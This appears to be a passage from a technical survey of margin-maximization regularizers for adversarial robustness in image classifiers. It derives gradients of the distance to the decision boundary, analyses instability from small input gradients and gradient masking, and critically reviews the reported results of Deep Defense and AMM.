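$$d\rho = u^\top d\hat x = -\frac{\hat g^\top d\hat x}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \frac{\nabla_\theta f(\hat x)^\top d\theta}{\|\hat g\|_2}.$$

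Computing the whole movement $d\hat x$ would require second derivatives, because the closest point can also slide along the boundary. But this sliding is perpendicular to $u$, so it doesn't change the distance to first order.

The numerator measures how much a change in the weights raises the logit margin at the boundary point, and the denominator is the margin's slope there. If an update raises $f(\hat x)$ by 0.1 and the slope is 0.5, the boundary moves about 0.2 farther away.

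On the circle, the boundary point closest to $(2, 0)$ is $(1, 0)$, where the input gradient is $(2, 0)$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $b$ is $-1$, so the formula gives $-1/2$, the correct value. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $a$ is $\|\hat x\|_2^2 - b = 0$, so there is no gain from raising the scale. This holds for any network, because rescaling the output leaves it at zero on the boundary. In the ReLU example, the formula also gives exactly zero for $w$.

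To use the formula, the training code runs an attack to find $\hat x$ and computes $\|\hat g\|_*$. It then treats both as constants and back-propagates from

$$\frac{h'(\rho)}{\|\hat g\|_*}\; f(\hat x, \theta),$$

where $h$ is the penalty function. Holding the denominator constant adds no error here, because $f(\hat x) = 0$. The attack doesn't have to be differentiable, and the code doesn't have to keep a record of its steps, so memory use no longer grows with their number.

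### Two published versions and their assumptions

Ding and colleagues published a version of the formula for MMA training in 2018. Their Proposition 2.1 uses the loss $L = -f$ and gives the margin's gradient as a scalar times the weight gradient of $L$ at the shortest successful perturbation $\delta^*$:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho = C\,\nabla_\theta L, \qquad C = \frac{\big\langle \nabla_\delta \|\delta^*\|,\; \nabla_\delta L \big\rangle}{\|\nabla_\delta L\|_2^2}$$

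The printed formula has the wrong sign. Lengthening the perturbation at $\delta^*$ raises the loss, so $C$ is positive, and the formula then implies that raising the loss increases the margin. This contradicts the remark just below it, which correctly recommends gradient descent on the loss. The error also appears in the circle example, where the printed formula gives $+0.5$ for $b$ instead of $-0.5$. It comes from a minus sign dropped in the last line of the proof, when solving for a multiplier. MMA training is unaffected because it lowers the loss at the boundary point.

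Xu and colleagues derived the formula again for DyART. Their Proposition 3 gives the speed at which the boundary moves away from an example during training, and their Theorem 4 uses this to give the gradient of any smooth penalty on the margin. The denominator is the dual norm of the input gradient, so the formula holds for every $\ell_p$ norm with $p \geq 1$, including $\ell_\infty$.

The two results rest on different assumptions. Ding and colleagues require a unique closest point, and a norm and a loss that are both twice continuously differentiable near it. They also require a matrix of derivatives to have full rank, which guarantees that the closest point moves smoothly when the weights change. An input at the centre of the circle has no unique closest point, since every boundary point is equally close. The smoothness condition excludes the $\ell_\infty$ norm and can fail for ReLU networks.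 For ReLU networks, they prove the weaker result that some direction in weight space lowers the loss at $\delta^*$ and thereby increases the margin.

Xu and colleagues require only that $f$ is differentiable at the boundary point and that this point moves smoothly over time. The point only has to be the closest among its neighbours on the boundary, and the formula then describes the distance to that part of the boundary. This matters because another part of the boundary can become the closest during training. The globally closest point then jumps to a distant location, while each locally closest point usually keeps moving smoothly. A locally closest point can also vanish when the boundary changes shape, and Xu and colleagues note that its speed then typically goes to infinity.

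MMA training also leaves out the coefficient. It minimizes cross-entropy at the boundary point. The parameter gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to that of a smoothed version of $L$, with a factor of exactly one half where the smoothed loss is zero. Two boundary points with slopes of 2 and 20 therefore get equal weight, while the exact formula gives the first ten times the weight of the second. Each example's gradient has the right direction, but the average over a batch differs from the gradient of the average margin. Xu and colleagues criticize MMA training for this reason.

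### When the boundary point is only approximate

A minimum-norm attack gives only an upper bound on the margin, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also notes, so the point it returns may not be the closest boundary point. This point can be wrong in two ways, which affect the gradient differently.

If the point is slightly off the boundary, $f$ is not quite zero, so the gradient again slightly rewards scaling $f$. Two DeepFool steps on the circle end at $(1.025, 0)$, where the formula gives a gradient of 0.025 for $a$ and $-0.488$ for $b$. This error is easy to remove. Ding and colleagues run PGD from the example, then use ten bisection steps to find where the line from the example through the result crosses the boundary. Each bisection step needs only a forward pass.

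If the point is on the boundary but isn't the closest one, bisection along the same line doesn't help. The equation for $d\hat x$ fixes only the part of the movement along $\hat g$, and sliding along the boundary changes the distance. The same ambiguity arises when fitting surfaces with neural networks. *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019) adds a fixed linear layer to make the points where a network's output is zero differentiable with respect to the weights. *DiffCD* (2024) follows it in choosing the smallest movement that satisfies the equation, which has no component along the boundary. Xu and colleagues point out that the classifier training in *Controlling Neural Level Sets* increases the distance to a boundary point that isn't the closest, so it doesn't directly increase the margin.

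With this choice, the change in distance is the formula's value multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient direction at the boundary. Ding and colleagues' scalar $C$ includes this cosine, but Xu and colleagues' coefficient does not. The two agree only at the true closest point, where the cosine is 1.

The earlier ellipse example, written as $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 = b$ with $b = 1$, shows the effect. From $(2, 1)$, DeepFool ends at $(1, 0)$, where the cosine is 0.71. Xu and colleagues' version gives a derivative of $-0.50$ with respect to $b$, and Ding and colleagues' version, with its sign corrected, gives $-0.35$. The true value, taken at the closest point, is $-0.42$. On a ResNet-18, where DeepFool's average cosine was 0.14, the two coefficients would differ by a factor of about seven. Such formulas therefore need an attack that finds the right direction as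 well as a point on the boundary.

### DyART's soft decision boundary

DyART finds its boundary points with FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack. Like DeepFool, FAB repeatedly moves to a linear approximation of the boundary, but it biases each move toward the original input, which helps keep the final point close to that input. The standard version approximates the boundary with every other class at every step, so the number of backward passes grows with the number of classes $K$.

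Xu and colleagues avoid this by replacing the highest rival score with a smooth function of all the rival scores:

$$\Phi(x;\beta) = z_y(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{k \neq y} e^{\beta z_k(x)}$$

The soft decision boundary, where $\Phi = 0$, is a single surface for all the rivals, so each attack step needs only one backward pass, as in PGD. DyART's 20 steps take about 40 passes through the network. With the standard version, 20 steps would take over 200 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and about 4,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. Still, 40 passes are about as many as three unrolled DeepFool steps take with nine rivals. DyART's gradient needs no second derivatives, but finding the boundary point still takes most of the computation.

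The smooth function is never below the highest rival score and exceeds it by at most $\log(K-1)/\beta$. Suppose the true class scores 5.0, two rivals score 4.9 each and the others are far lower. With $\beta = 5$, the smooth function is $4.9 + (\log 2)/5$, or about 5.04. This is above the true class's score, so the point is past the soft boundary even though the network still classifies it correctly. Because the smooth function is never below the highest rival score, the soft boundary lies between a correctly classified example and the exact boundary, and the distance to it, the soft margin, is never longer than the true margin. With $\beta = 5$, the true class's lead on the soft boundary is at most 0.44 with ten classes and 1.06 with 200. A larger $\beta$ brings the boundaries closer together.

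This gap is measured in scores, so the soft margin, unlike the true margin, depends on their scale. Multiplying all the scores by ten moves the soft boundary outward toward the exact boundary, just as multiplying $\beta$ by ten would. At the soft boundary, the derivative of $\Phi$ with respect to the scale is $H/\beta$, where $H$ is the entropy of the rival classes' softmax weights at temperature $1/\beta$. This entropy is near zero when one rival dominates and $\log(K-1)$ when all are tied. DyART therefore still rewards larger scores a little when several rivals are close. This reward is limited because the soft margin can't exceed the true margin, whereas the constant-denominator shortcut rewards larger scores indefinitely.

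Xu and colleagues check each boundary point before training on it. The logit margin there must be within 0.1 of zero, and more than 90% of the pixels with the largest change must have moved in the direction that lowers $f$. With 20 steps, about 95% of the points for correctly classified examples pass, and DyART discards the rest.

These checks leave out one condition for a closest point in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If a pixel has changed by less than the maximum, the logit margin must have zero slope with respect to it, because otherwise the attack could change that pixel further at no extra $\ell_\infty$ distance and then shorten the perturbation. Xu and colleagues found that even an approximate version of this condition holds only after far more steps than are practical during training. But their proof uses the condition to replace a sum over the fully changed pixels with the $\ell_1$ norm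 of the whole gradient. If the partly changed pixels account for half of that norm, the denominator is twice the sum in the proof, and the example gets half the weight. So the gradient DyART uses in training only approximates the exact gradient in its theory. Brooks and colleagues later tested how much DyART's individual components contribute to robustness, and a later section reports their results.

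## Instability when input gradients are small

DeepFool and the one-step methods divide a score lead by the norm of the input gradient at the training example. If the network is nearly flat there, the estimated distance and its weight gradient become very large. The exact formula from the previous section instead divides by the norm of the input gradient at the boundary point. On the circle, that norm is 2 for any starting point.

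### A step from a nearly flat point

The linearized distance $|f|/\|g\|$ grows as $1/\|g\|$. Its weight gradient is the sum of a score term, which grows at the same rate, and a slope term, $\frac{f}{\|g\|_2^2}M^\top v$, where $v$ is the unit vector along $g$. Since $v$ does not shrink with $g$, the slope term generally grows as $1/\|g\|^2$.

The circle example shows both effects if we start inside the circle and treat the inner class as the true one. The inner class's score lead is $b - \|x - m\|_2^2$, where $b = 1$ and the centre $m$, initially at the origin, is now an adjustable weight. At $x = (0.01, 0)$ the lead is 0.9999 and the gradient norm is 0.02, so one step gives an estimated distance of about 50, while the true distance is 0.99. The last column of the table shows how fast the estimate changes as the centre moves towards $x$. The true distance changes at a rate of 1 in every row.

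| Distance of $x$ from the centre | Gradient norm | True distance to the boundary | One-step estimate | Derivative of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.95 | 50.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 50.0 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 500 | 500,000 |

DeepFool doesn't correct this error. Its first step from $(0.01, 0)$ lands at $(50.005, 0)$, far outside the circle, and the algorithm stops because the prediction has changed. Even if it continued, it would still be 1.76 from the starting point after six steps, because each step from far outside only about halves the distance to the centre.

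The size of the error has a simple formula. Along the shortest path to the boundary, the lead falls from $f(x)$ to zero over the distance $\rho$, so its average slope is $f(x)/\rho$. Dividing the one-step estimate by the true distance gives

$$\frac{\hat\rho}{\rho} = \frac{\text{average slope on the way to the boundary}}{\text{slope at } x}.$$

At $(0.01, 0)$ the average slope is 1.01 but the slope at the point is 0.02, so the estimate is about 50 times too long. The error occurs because the function is flatter at this point than around it, so a function that is equally flat all the way to the boundary causes no error.

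DeepFool's later steps therefore correct only estimates that are too short. If the function gets steadily steeper along the first step, that step crosses the boundary and DeepFool stops.

The direction of the step also becomes unreliable. Moving from $(0.01, 0)$ to $(-0.01, 0)$ reverses the gradient. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) bounds the change in gradient direction caused by a perturbation of fixed length $\epsilon$ along the loss gradient. The bound is proportional to $\epsilon$ times the ratio of the Hessian norm to the gradient norm. For the circle's score function, this ratio is 0.5 at $(2, 0)$ and 100 at $(0.01, 0)$.

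If the input gradient $g$ is exactly zero, the estimate is infinite and its derivative may be undefined, because the derivative of $\|g\|_2$ is $g/\|g\|_2$, which is $0/0$ at zero. Automatic differentiation of a square root of summed squares therefore returns NaN there, although some libraries' built-in norm functions return zero instead. A single NaN makes the gradient for the whole batch NaN, and the next update then makes the weights NaN too.

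### Where small gradients come from

Inactive ReLU units pass no gradient back to the input, so the input gradient is exactly zero if no hidden unit is active in the two-layer network that Yan and colleagues use to explain *Deep Defense*. This is unlikely with hundreds of hidden units, but the gradient can also be small because the contributions of the active units nearly cancel.

A second cause is computing distances from class probabilities instead of scores. With two classes, a lead of $f$ gives the true class a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, which flattens out as it approaches 1. Applying the linearized distance to the difference between the two probabilities gives $\sinh(f)/\|g\|$ instead of $f/\|g\|$. For a lead of 1, this estimate is 18% longer. In the earlier linear example, where the lead is 20 and the true distance is 4, the estimate is about 48.5 million. In 32-bit arithmetic,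 $p$ rounds to exactly 1 in that example, and its computed gradient is zero.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients when attacking two trained image classifiers that often assigned a probability of exactly 1 to one class, and traced the problem to floating-point limits. Using scores instead of probabilities avoids this problem, as *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) points out for another gradient-based robustness estimate. DeepFool uses scores, but Huang and colleagues' 2015 formula used probabilities.

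Gradients of the cross-entropy loss saturate in the same way because they contain the factor $1 - p$. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports that an ordinary ResNet-18, after 20 epochs, had an average loss-gradient norm of 0.0001 on training images and 0.25 on test images. A regularizer based on loss gradients would therefore start with almost no signal on the training images, even though PGD fooled this network on every image.

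Training can also make the network itself less sensitive to changes in its input. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* reports that, when training continued long after the test loss had reached its best value, points away from the decision boundary were increasingly likely to have vanishingly small loss gradients. Many of these were computed as exactly zero.

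Ding and colleagues found a different kind of flattening in MMA training. Their first objective used correctly classified examples only at their boundary points. They attacked 50 training and 50 test images with PGD at a radius of 8/255, kept the attacks that failed, and plotted the logit margin along the line from each image to its perturbed version. The curves were flatter than those of a network trained adversarially at a fixed radius. Ding and colleagues concluded that the flatness made PGD less efficient at finding the boundary points that MMA training needs.

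Ding and colleagues' original objective did nothing to keep the correct class's lead high at the unperturbed image. If the lead there is small and the boundary is some distance away, the average slope between the image and the boundary must also be small. They therefore added the ordinary loss on unperturbed examples, weighting it one third and the original objective two thirds. Most of the curves became steeper, and the losses at the perturbed images fell.

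### What each remedy does

Elsayed and colleagues add a constant of about $10^{-6}$ to the denominator. This prevents division by zero but barely changes the estimate when the gradient is small but nonzero. At $(0.01, 0)$, the estimate changes from 49.995 to 49.993. At the centre of the circle, the estimate is a million instead of infinite. Correcting the estimate at $(0.01, 0)$ would take a constant of 0.99, but this would reduce the estimate at $(2, 0)$ from 0.75 to 0.60. A large constant also makes the estimate depend on the scale of the scores, so training could again increase the estimated distance by multiplying all the scores by the same factor.

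The constant doesn't prevent undefined derivatives either, because $\|g\|$ and $10^{-6} + \|g\|$ have the same derivative. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this problem with their stop-gradient shortcut. Code that differentiates through the norm can put the constant under the square root instead, as in $\sqrt{\|g\|_2^2 + \varepsilon^2}$, whose derivative at zero is zero.

Searching back along the step corrects the distance. For the 50-unit step from $(0.01, 0)$, the ten rounds of bisection in MMA training place the boundary between 0.98 and 1.03 units away. But the search doesn't change the step's direction, so it may still find a distant part of the boundary.

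Clipping the perturbed input to the valid pixel range also shortens the step. *Adversarial Frontiers* includes this range in its definition of the smallest perturbation. If both coordinates must lie between 0 and 1, clipping moves $(50.005, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ and gives the correct distance of 0.99, but only because the boundary happens to meet the edge of the range there. For real images, clipping limits the step only loosely, since a perturbation that stays in the range can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to 28 on MNIST and 55 on CIFAR-10, while typical margins are around 1 or 2 on MNIST and well below 1 on CIFAR-10. Clipped pixels also stay at the edge of the range when the weights change slightly, so no gradient flows through them.

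Another option is to replace the slope at the example with the steepest slope nearby. CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness, does this by sampling gradients at random points around an input. *On Extensions of CLEVER* argues that such sampling is likely to reach points outside a small region of misleading gradients. Within 0.5 of $(0.01, 0)$, the steepest slope is 1.02, which would give a distance of 0.98. The extra gradients would add considerable computation to each training step.

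The remaining remedies limit the wrong estimate's effect on training but do not correct the estimate. Their importance depends on whether the network classifies the example correctly.

For a correctly classified example, an exponential penalty keeps the gradient from exploding. With $c = 2$, the value used in the MNIST experiments with AMM, the penalty $e^{-c\hat\rho}$ would be 0.14 at the true distance of 0.99. At the estimated distance of 50, it is $e^{-100}$, or about $10^{-44}$, which is still negligible when multiplied by a derivative of 5,000. The example therefore drops out of the regularizer without warning, however close the boundary is. A hinge penalty also drops the example once the estimate exceeds $\gamma$.

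For a misclassified example, the penalty can become very large. In *Deep Defense* it is $e^{5s}$, where $s$ is the relative distance. For an image with a norm of 10, a distance of 1 gives a penalty of 1.6 and a distance of 50 gives $7 \times 10^{10}$. Beyond a distance of about 177, the exponential overflows in 32-bit arithmetic.

Elsayed and colleagues clip the loss at a threshold, which they found helps when the denominator is small. Clipping matters mainly for misclassified examples, whose hinge penalty has no upper limit. Above the threshold, the clipped loss is constant, so the example contributes no gradient through the margin term. The cross-entropy term can still correct its classification.

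In *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, Yan and colleagues clip the weight gradients instead. They rescale any gradient tensor whose norm exceeds 10, to avoid abnormally large updates that might disrupt the classification loss. This limits the size of an update but leaves its direction unchanged. Suppose one example contributes a faulty gradient of norm 5,000 and the rest of the batch contributes one of norm 5 in another direction. Rescaling the total to 10 divides both by 500, so the rest of the batch contributes only 0.01 and the faulty gradient still determines almost all of the update. Rescaling also doesn't help if the gradient is already infinite or undefined.

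The same paper truncates abnormally long perturbations, but only for the inverse penalty $R(t) = 1/(1-t)$. For a misclassified example, $t = d\hat\rho$. The penalty is 100 at $t = 0.99$ but $-100$ at $t = 1.01$, so without truncation an overestimated distance could turn a large penalty into a large reward. A similar limit on the exponent would keep the exponential penalty bounded.

Yan and colleagues often start from a trained network, which reduces the number of misclassified examples and therefore the number of terms that can explode. Starting this way doesn't remove flat regions, and long ordinary training may even have created some.

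Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalized the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. This norm changed drastically early in training, even though they started from trained networks. They needed an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, and a warm-up learning rate of about $10^{-5}$. Without these, accuracy collapsed even in networks with smooth activation functions.

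In *Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks*, Weinstein, Fine and Hel-Or (2020) measure distance at the last layer instead of in input space, because the linear approximation in input space quickly loses accuracy away from the boundary. At the last layer, the denominator is the norm of the difference between two weight vectors, which doesn't depend on the input. To stop the network from increasing this distance by scaling up its features, they take account of the largest feature norm in each batch. Using the last-layer distance avoids dividing by small input gradients, but it doesn't directly control the margin in input space.

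### Raising the estimate without moving the boundary

Methods that only limit an estimate's effect do not stop a network from increasing its estimated distance by becoming flatter at the training example while the boundary stays in place. For example, suppose a one-dimensional network computes $f(x) = 1 - x^k$ for positive $x$, where $k$ is an adjustable weight. The boundary is at $x = 1$ for every $k$, so a training example at $x = 0.5$ always has a true margin of 0.5.

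| $k$ | Lead at 0.5 | Slope at 0.5 | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.06 | 15.9 |

Gradient descent on the penalty would keep raising $k$. More DeepFool steps wouldn't help, because for $k$ above 1 the function gets steeper towards the boundary and the first step always crosses it. Elsayed and colleagues' stop-gradient shortcut removes the direct incentive to reduce the slope but still rewards the higher lead. At $k = 2$ the derivative of the estimate with respect to $k$ is 0.17 with the shortcut and 0.32 without it, while the true margin's derivative is zero. Searching back along the step finds the true distance of 0.5 for every $k$, which removes the incentive to raise $k$ in this example.

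This is a form of gradient masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes masking as making gradients useless to an attack, for instance because they are too small or point the wrong way. Goodfellow's extreme example rounds each pixel value up to the nearest of 255 levels before the network receives it. The image looks almost the same, but the gradient is zero nearly everywhere, so a gradient-based estimate indicates great robustness. He stresses that the user gets no warning of the error. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls masking one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later fails.

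Training against a linear approximation has produced gradient masking before. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that adversarially trained networks can develop sharp curvature around data points, which makes one-step attacks fail. Gomes found the same in networks trained with FGSM, but their loss gradients were unusually large rather than small, and the loss rose steeply near the image before falling again. A steep slope makes the estimated adversarial distance smaller, so a perturbation regularizer should discourage this kind of masking and favour the kind with small gradients.

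Masking and unstable training can also occur together. TRADES, a fixed-radius method, penalizes differences between a network's outputs for an image and its perturbed version. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes a training run that became unstable at epoch 102. The weight gradient of this penalty spiked, and at the same points the direction of the total weight gradient differed sharply before and after an update. The paper attributes the instability largely to pushing the two sets of outputs to match.

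Small gradients don't always indicate masking. Gomes tested three ResNet-18 networks trained with a penalty on the input gradients of all their scores, and his checks found no sign of masking in any of them. The perturbations from FGSM and PGD pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.58 to 0.67, compared with 0.06 in an ordinary ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs. But the small gradients gave only limited robustness. The most strongly penalized network had an average loss-gradient norm of 0.025, close to the 0.020 of a network trained with PGD at 8/255. Under AutoAttack at that radius, it classified 10% of test images correctly, compared with 27.5% for the PGD-trained network. The two networks' distances to the decision boundary evidently differed quite a lot, even though their gradients at the images were similar in size.

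Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained much better results on ImageNet with a Swin transformer, a recent type of image classifier with smooth activation functions. Penalizing the loss gradient at unaltered images gave 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training. Since AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, gradient masking is unlikely to explain most of this robustness. The gradient can't change as abruptly in a smooth network, so reducing it at the image probably also reduces it nearby.

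In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-50 trained with the gradient penalty had 6.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 16.9% on unaltered images when it used ReLUs. With GELUs, which are smooth, it had 30.0% and 60.3%. The low accuracy on unaltered images suggests that the ReLU network failed to train, not that its gradients were masked. The researchers attribute the failure to jumps in the input gradient, which can prevent gradient descent from reducing the penalty, although Yan and colleagues' ImageNet training shows that this doesn't always happen. Neither Gomes nor Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested an unrolled DeepFool regularizer, which divides by the gradient norm instead of just penalizing it.

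That division could cause problems on misclassified images. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' transformer, many of these images had small loss gradients after training with the gradient penalty, whereas most had large ones after adversarial training. The factor $1 - p$ is at least one half when the network is wrong, so saturation can't explain the small loss gradients, and the score gradients are probably small too. A regularizer that shrank the score gradients in the same way would overestimate distances for misclassified images, whose penalty grows exponentially with distance.

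## Measured gains and what stronger attacks found

In their 2018 and 2019 papers, Yan and colleagues increased the average DeepFool distance of every network they trained, often roughly doubling it. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, usually slightly. But they used DeepFool both in the regularizer and as the main measure of success, and neither paper used attacks as strong as today's standard ones. In 2025 Brooks and colleagues applied such attacks to simpler, one-step versions of the idea. One of their networks classified 49% of the images correctly under a gradient-based attack but only 0.13% under AutoAttack.

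### The *Deep Defense* results

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned trained networks with the regularizer, for 5 epochs on MNIST, 50 on CIFAR-10 and up to 10 on ImageNet. The table shows each measure before and after fine-tuning. The relative distance is the length of the DeepFool perturbation divided by the norm of the image, averaged over the test set. The PGD attack had an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

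| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Relative DeepFool distance | Carlini–Wagner distance | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.31 → 98.65 | 0.111 → 0.225 | 0.84 → 1.58 | 1.2 → 33.2 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.02 → 99.34 | 0.205 → 0.284 | 1.40 → 1.84 | 26.2 → 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 79.74 → 81.70 | 0.0259 → 0.0532 | 0.29 → 0.47 | 21.3 → 45.1 |
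| CIFAR-10, NIN | 89.64 → 89.96 | 0.0420 → 0.0558 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 34.4 → 51.1 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.91 → 57.11 | 0.00298 → 0.00454 | not measured | not measured |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.64 → 69.66 | 0.00163 → 0.00243 | not measured | not measured |

The Carlini–Wagner attack was not used in training, and it also needed larger perturbations after fine-tuning. The gains were smaller than those measured with DeepFool on all four networks. On the fully connected network, the distance grew by 88% under Carlini–Wagner and 102% under DeepFool. On NIN, it grew by 22% and 33%, respectively.

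Yan and colleagues compared *Deep Defense* with two other methods on the small datasets. One was Parseval training, which constrains the weight matrices to limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. The other was adversarial training on a fixed set of DeepFool examples. *Deep Defense* beat both on every measure in the table, though sometimes narrowly. On NIN, adversarial training reached a relative distance of 0.0525 and a Carlini–Wagner distance of 0.48, compared with 0.0558 and 0.50 for *Deep Defense*.

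A fixed set of adversarial examples is a weak baseline, because the examples lose their effect as the network changes. Yan and colleagues also tried adversarial training with fresh FGSM examples, and found that the regularizer did better in most cases and that combining the two did better still. They did not compare the regularizer with PGD training, which Mądry and colleagues had published the year before. They report no baselines on ImageNet, because neither alternative reached satisfactory accuracy on unaltered images. They acknowledge that Parseval training might have fallen short because they didn't search enough settings.

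### Weaknesses in the evaluation

The average distance covers the whole test set, including images that the network misclassifies before any attack. The distance from those images to a boundary doesn't measure robustness, and they make up about 30% of the test set for ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

Relative distances from different papers are also hard to compare. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) used the same measure and reported 0.0121 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 88.79% accuracy. Yan and colleagues reported 0.0420 for their undefended NIN, which had similar accuracy. The 3.5-fold difference between these undefended networks is larger than the regularizer's largest gain, which was 2.1-fold. The architectures differ, and the two groups may also have scaled their pixels differently.

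For FGSM, Yan and colleagues chose the radius separately for each architecture, as the smallest one at which their own network misclassified half of the perturbed images. Their network therefore scores 50% by construction, and the other methods score whatever they happen to reach at that radius. Comparing networks at one radius is still legitimate, but the size of the lead depends on which radius it is. One of the conference reviewers of Yan and colleagues' paper asked what would happen if another method's 50% point set the radius. Results at smaller radii give a partial answer. On NIN, the regularized network leads adversarial training by 4 points at the full radius, 12 points at half of it and 2 points at a fifth. (At half the radius, the paper prints 88.93% for both regularized MNIST networks, which looks like a copying error.)

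The ImageNet perturbations were extremely small. For ResNet-18, fine-tuning increased the average FGSM perturbation from 0.07% to 0.11% of the largest pixel value in the image. One grey level in an 8-bit image is 0.39% of the full range, so even after fine-tuning, a change of less than a third of a grey level was enough on average to cause a misclassification.

The PGD radius of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 is about 2.6/255, less than a third of today's usual 8/255. Yan and colleagues don't state the number of PGD steps, which can greatly affect measured robustness. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image encoders at a fixed $\ell_2$ radius. None of the encoders had been trained with a perturbation regularizer. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct classifications after 10 PGD steps but only 8.4% after 200, while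 another encoder lost only 2 percentage points. Accuracy after 10 steps had almost no rank correlation (−0.006) with the size of the later drop.

Their analysis also suggests how a one-step regularizer can mislead. They show that an image survives an attack of radius $\epsilon$ if

$$\frac{\text{linearized distance}}{\epsilon} \;>\; 1 - \text{shortfall} + \text{drift}.$$

The linearized distance here is measured to the boundary with the highest-scoring rival class. The shortfall is the reduction in logit margin that the input gradient predicts minus the reduction that a single attack step achieves. The drift is the further reduction that PGD achieves. Both are expressed as fractions of the predicted reduction. A one-step regularizer raises the left-hand side, but a longer attack can cancel the gain if training also increases the drift. Across the 42 encoders, the median drift after 10 steps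 had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss of accuracy.

One reviewer of *Deep Defense* called the comparisons "not very rigorous" because there were no error bars. Another asked how much longer an epoch takes with the regularizer, which the 2019 paper later answered, and wanted the supplement's results from stronger attacks in the main paper. Those Carlini–Wagner and PGD results stayed in the supplement, where Yan and colleagues added that results from different initial networks were very similar, with a variance below 0.003 in the $\ell_2$ distance. If they meant variance in the statistical sense, the standard deviation could be as high as 0.055, about half of the 0.10 that NIN gained under DeepFool.

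### What AMM gained

*Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* aimed at accuracy on unaltered images instead of robustness. Yan and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, adding CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The table shows some of their results, with margins estimated by DeepFool.

| Dataset and network | Test error (%) | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|
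| MNIST, LeNet | 0.87 → 0.56 | 1.07 → 2.21 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 5.96 → 5.75 | 0.16 → 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | 5.75 → 5.61 | 0.11 → 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100, NIN | 37.75 → 34.49 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 1.91 → 1.82 | 0.40 → 1.17 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.85 → 23.54 | 0.82 → 1.74 |
| ImageNet, SENet-50 | 22.37 → 22.19 | 1.19 → 1.92 |

Most of the improvements in accuracy are small. On CIFAR-10, the regularized ResNet-56 classifies 21 more of the 10,000 test images correctly, a gain of 0.21 percentage points. The sampling error of a 6% error rate on a test set of that size is about 0.24 percentage points, so this result alone is inconclusive. Yan and colleagues give standard deviations only for MNIST. But the error fell in all 24 combinations of dataset and network, which is very unlikely to be chance.

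Some of the improvement could come from additional training. For ImageNet, Yan and colleagues downloaded the reference networks and fine-tuned the regularized versions for up to 10 or 20 more epochs. They did not include a network fine-tuned for equally long without the regularizer.

The regularizer helped more when the training data were scarce or unreliable. A fully connected network trained with AMM on 20,000 MNIST images had an error of 1.54%, lower than the 1.81% of an ordinary network trained on all 60,000. When 55,000 of the 60,000 training labels were random, the error stayed below 10% with AMM and exceeded 40% without it.

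The margins are harder to interpret than the error rates because they were again measured only with DeepFool, which often overestimates distances. On one CIFAR-10 network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a median distance of 0.15 with DeepFool and 0.10 with SuperDeepFool. If the same factor applied to the regularized ResNet-56, its average margin would be about 0.2 instead of 0.32. For comparison, Paiton and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 classified 51% of images correctly at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1, 2% at 0.25 and none at 0.5. An adversarially trained one still classified 65% correctly at 0.5. If the pixel scales match, AMM's improvement over ordinary training is therefore real, but most of its margins would probably fall short of 0.5.

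The ImageNet margins seem to be measured on standardized pixels rather than the usual scale of 0 to 1. In *Deep Defense*, ResNet-18's average distance was 0.69 and its average relative distance was 0.00163, which implies image norms of around 420. A 224×224 colour image with values between 0 and 1 can't have a norm above 388, so the pixels must have been standardized. AMM's starting margin for the same architecture was 0.70, which suggests that it used the same units. Standardization usually divides ImageNet pixels by about 0.225, so ResNet-50's margins of 0.82 and 1.74 would be about 0.18 and 0.39 on the usual scale.

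### What AutoAttack consists of

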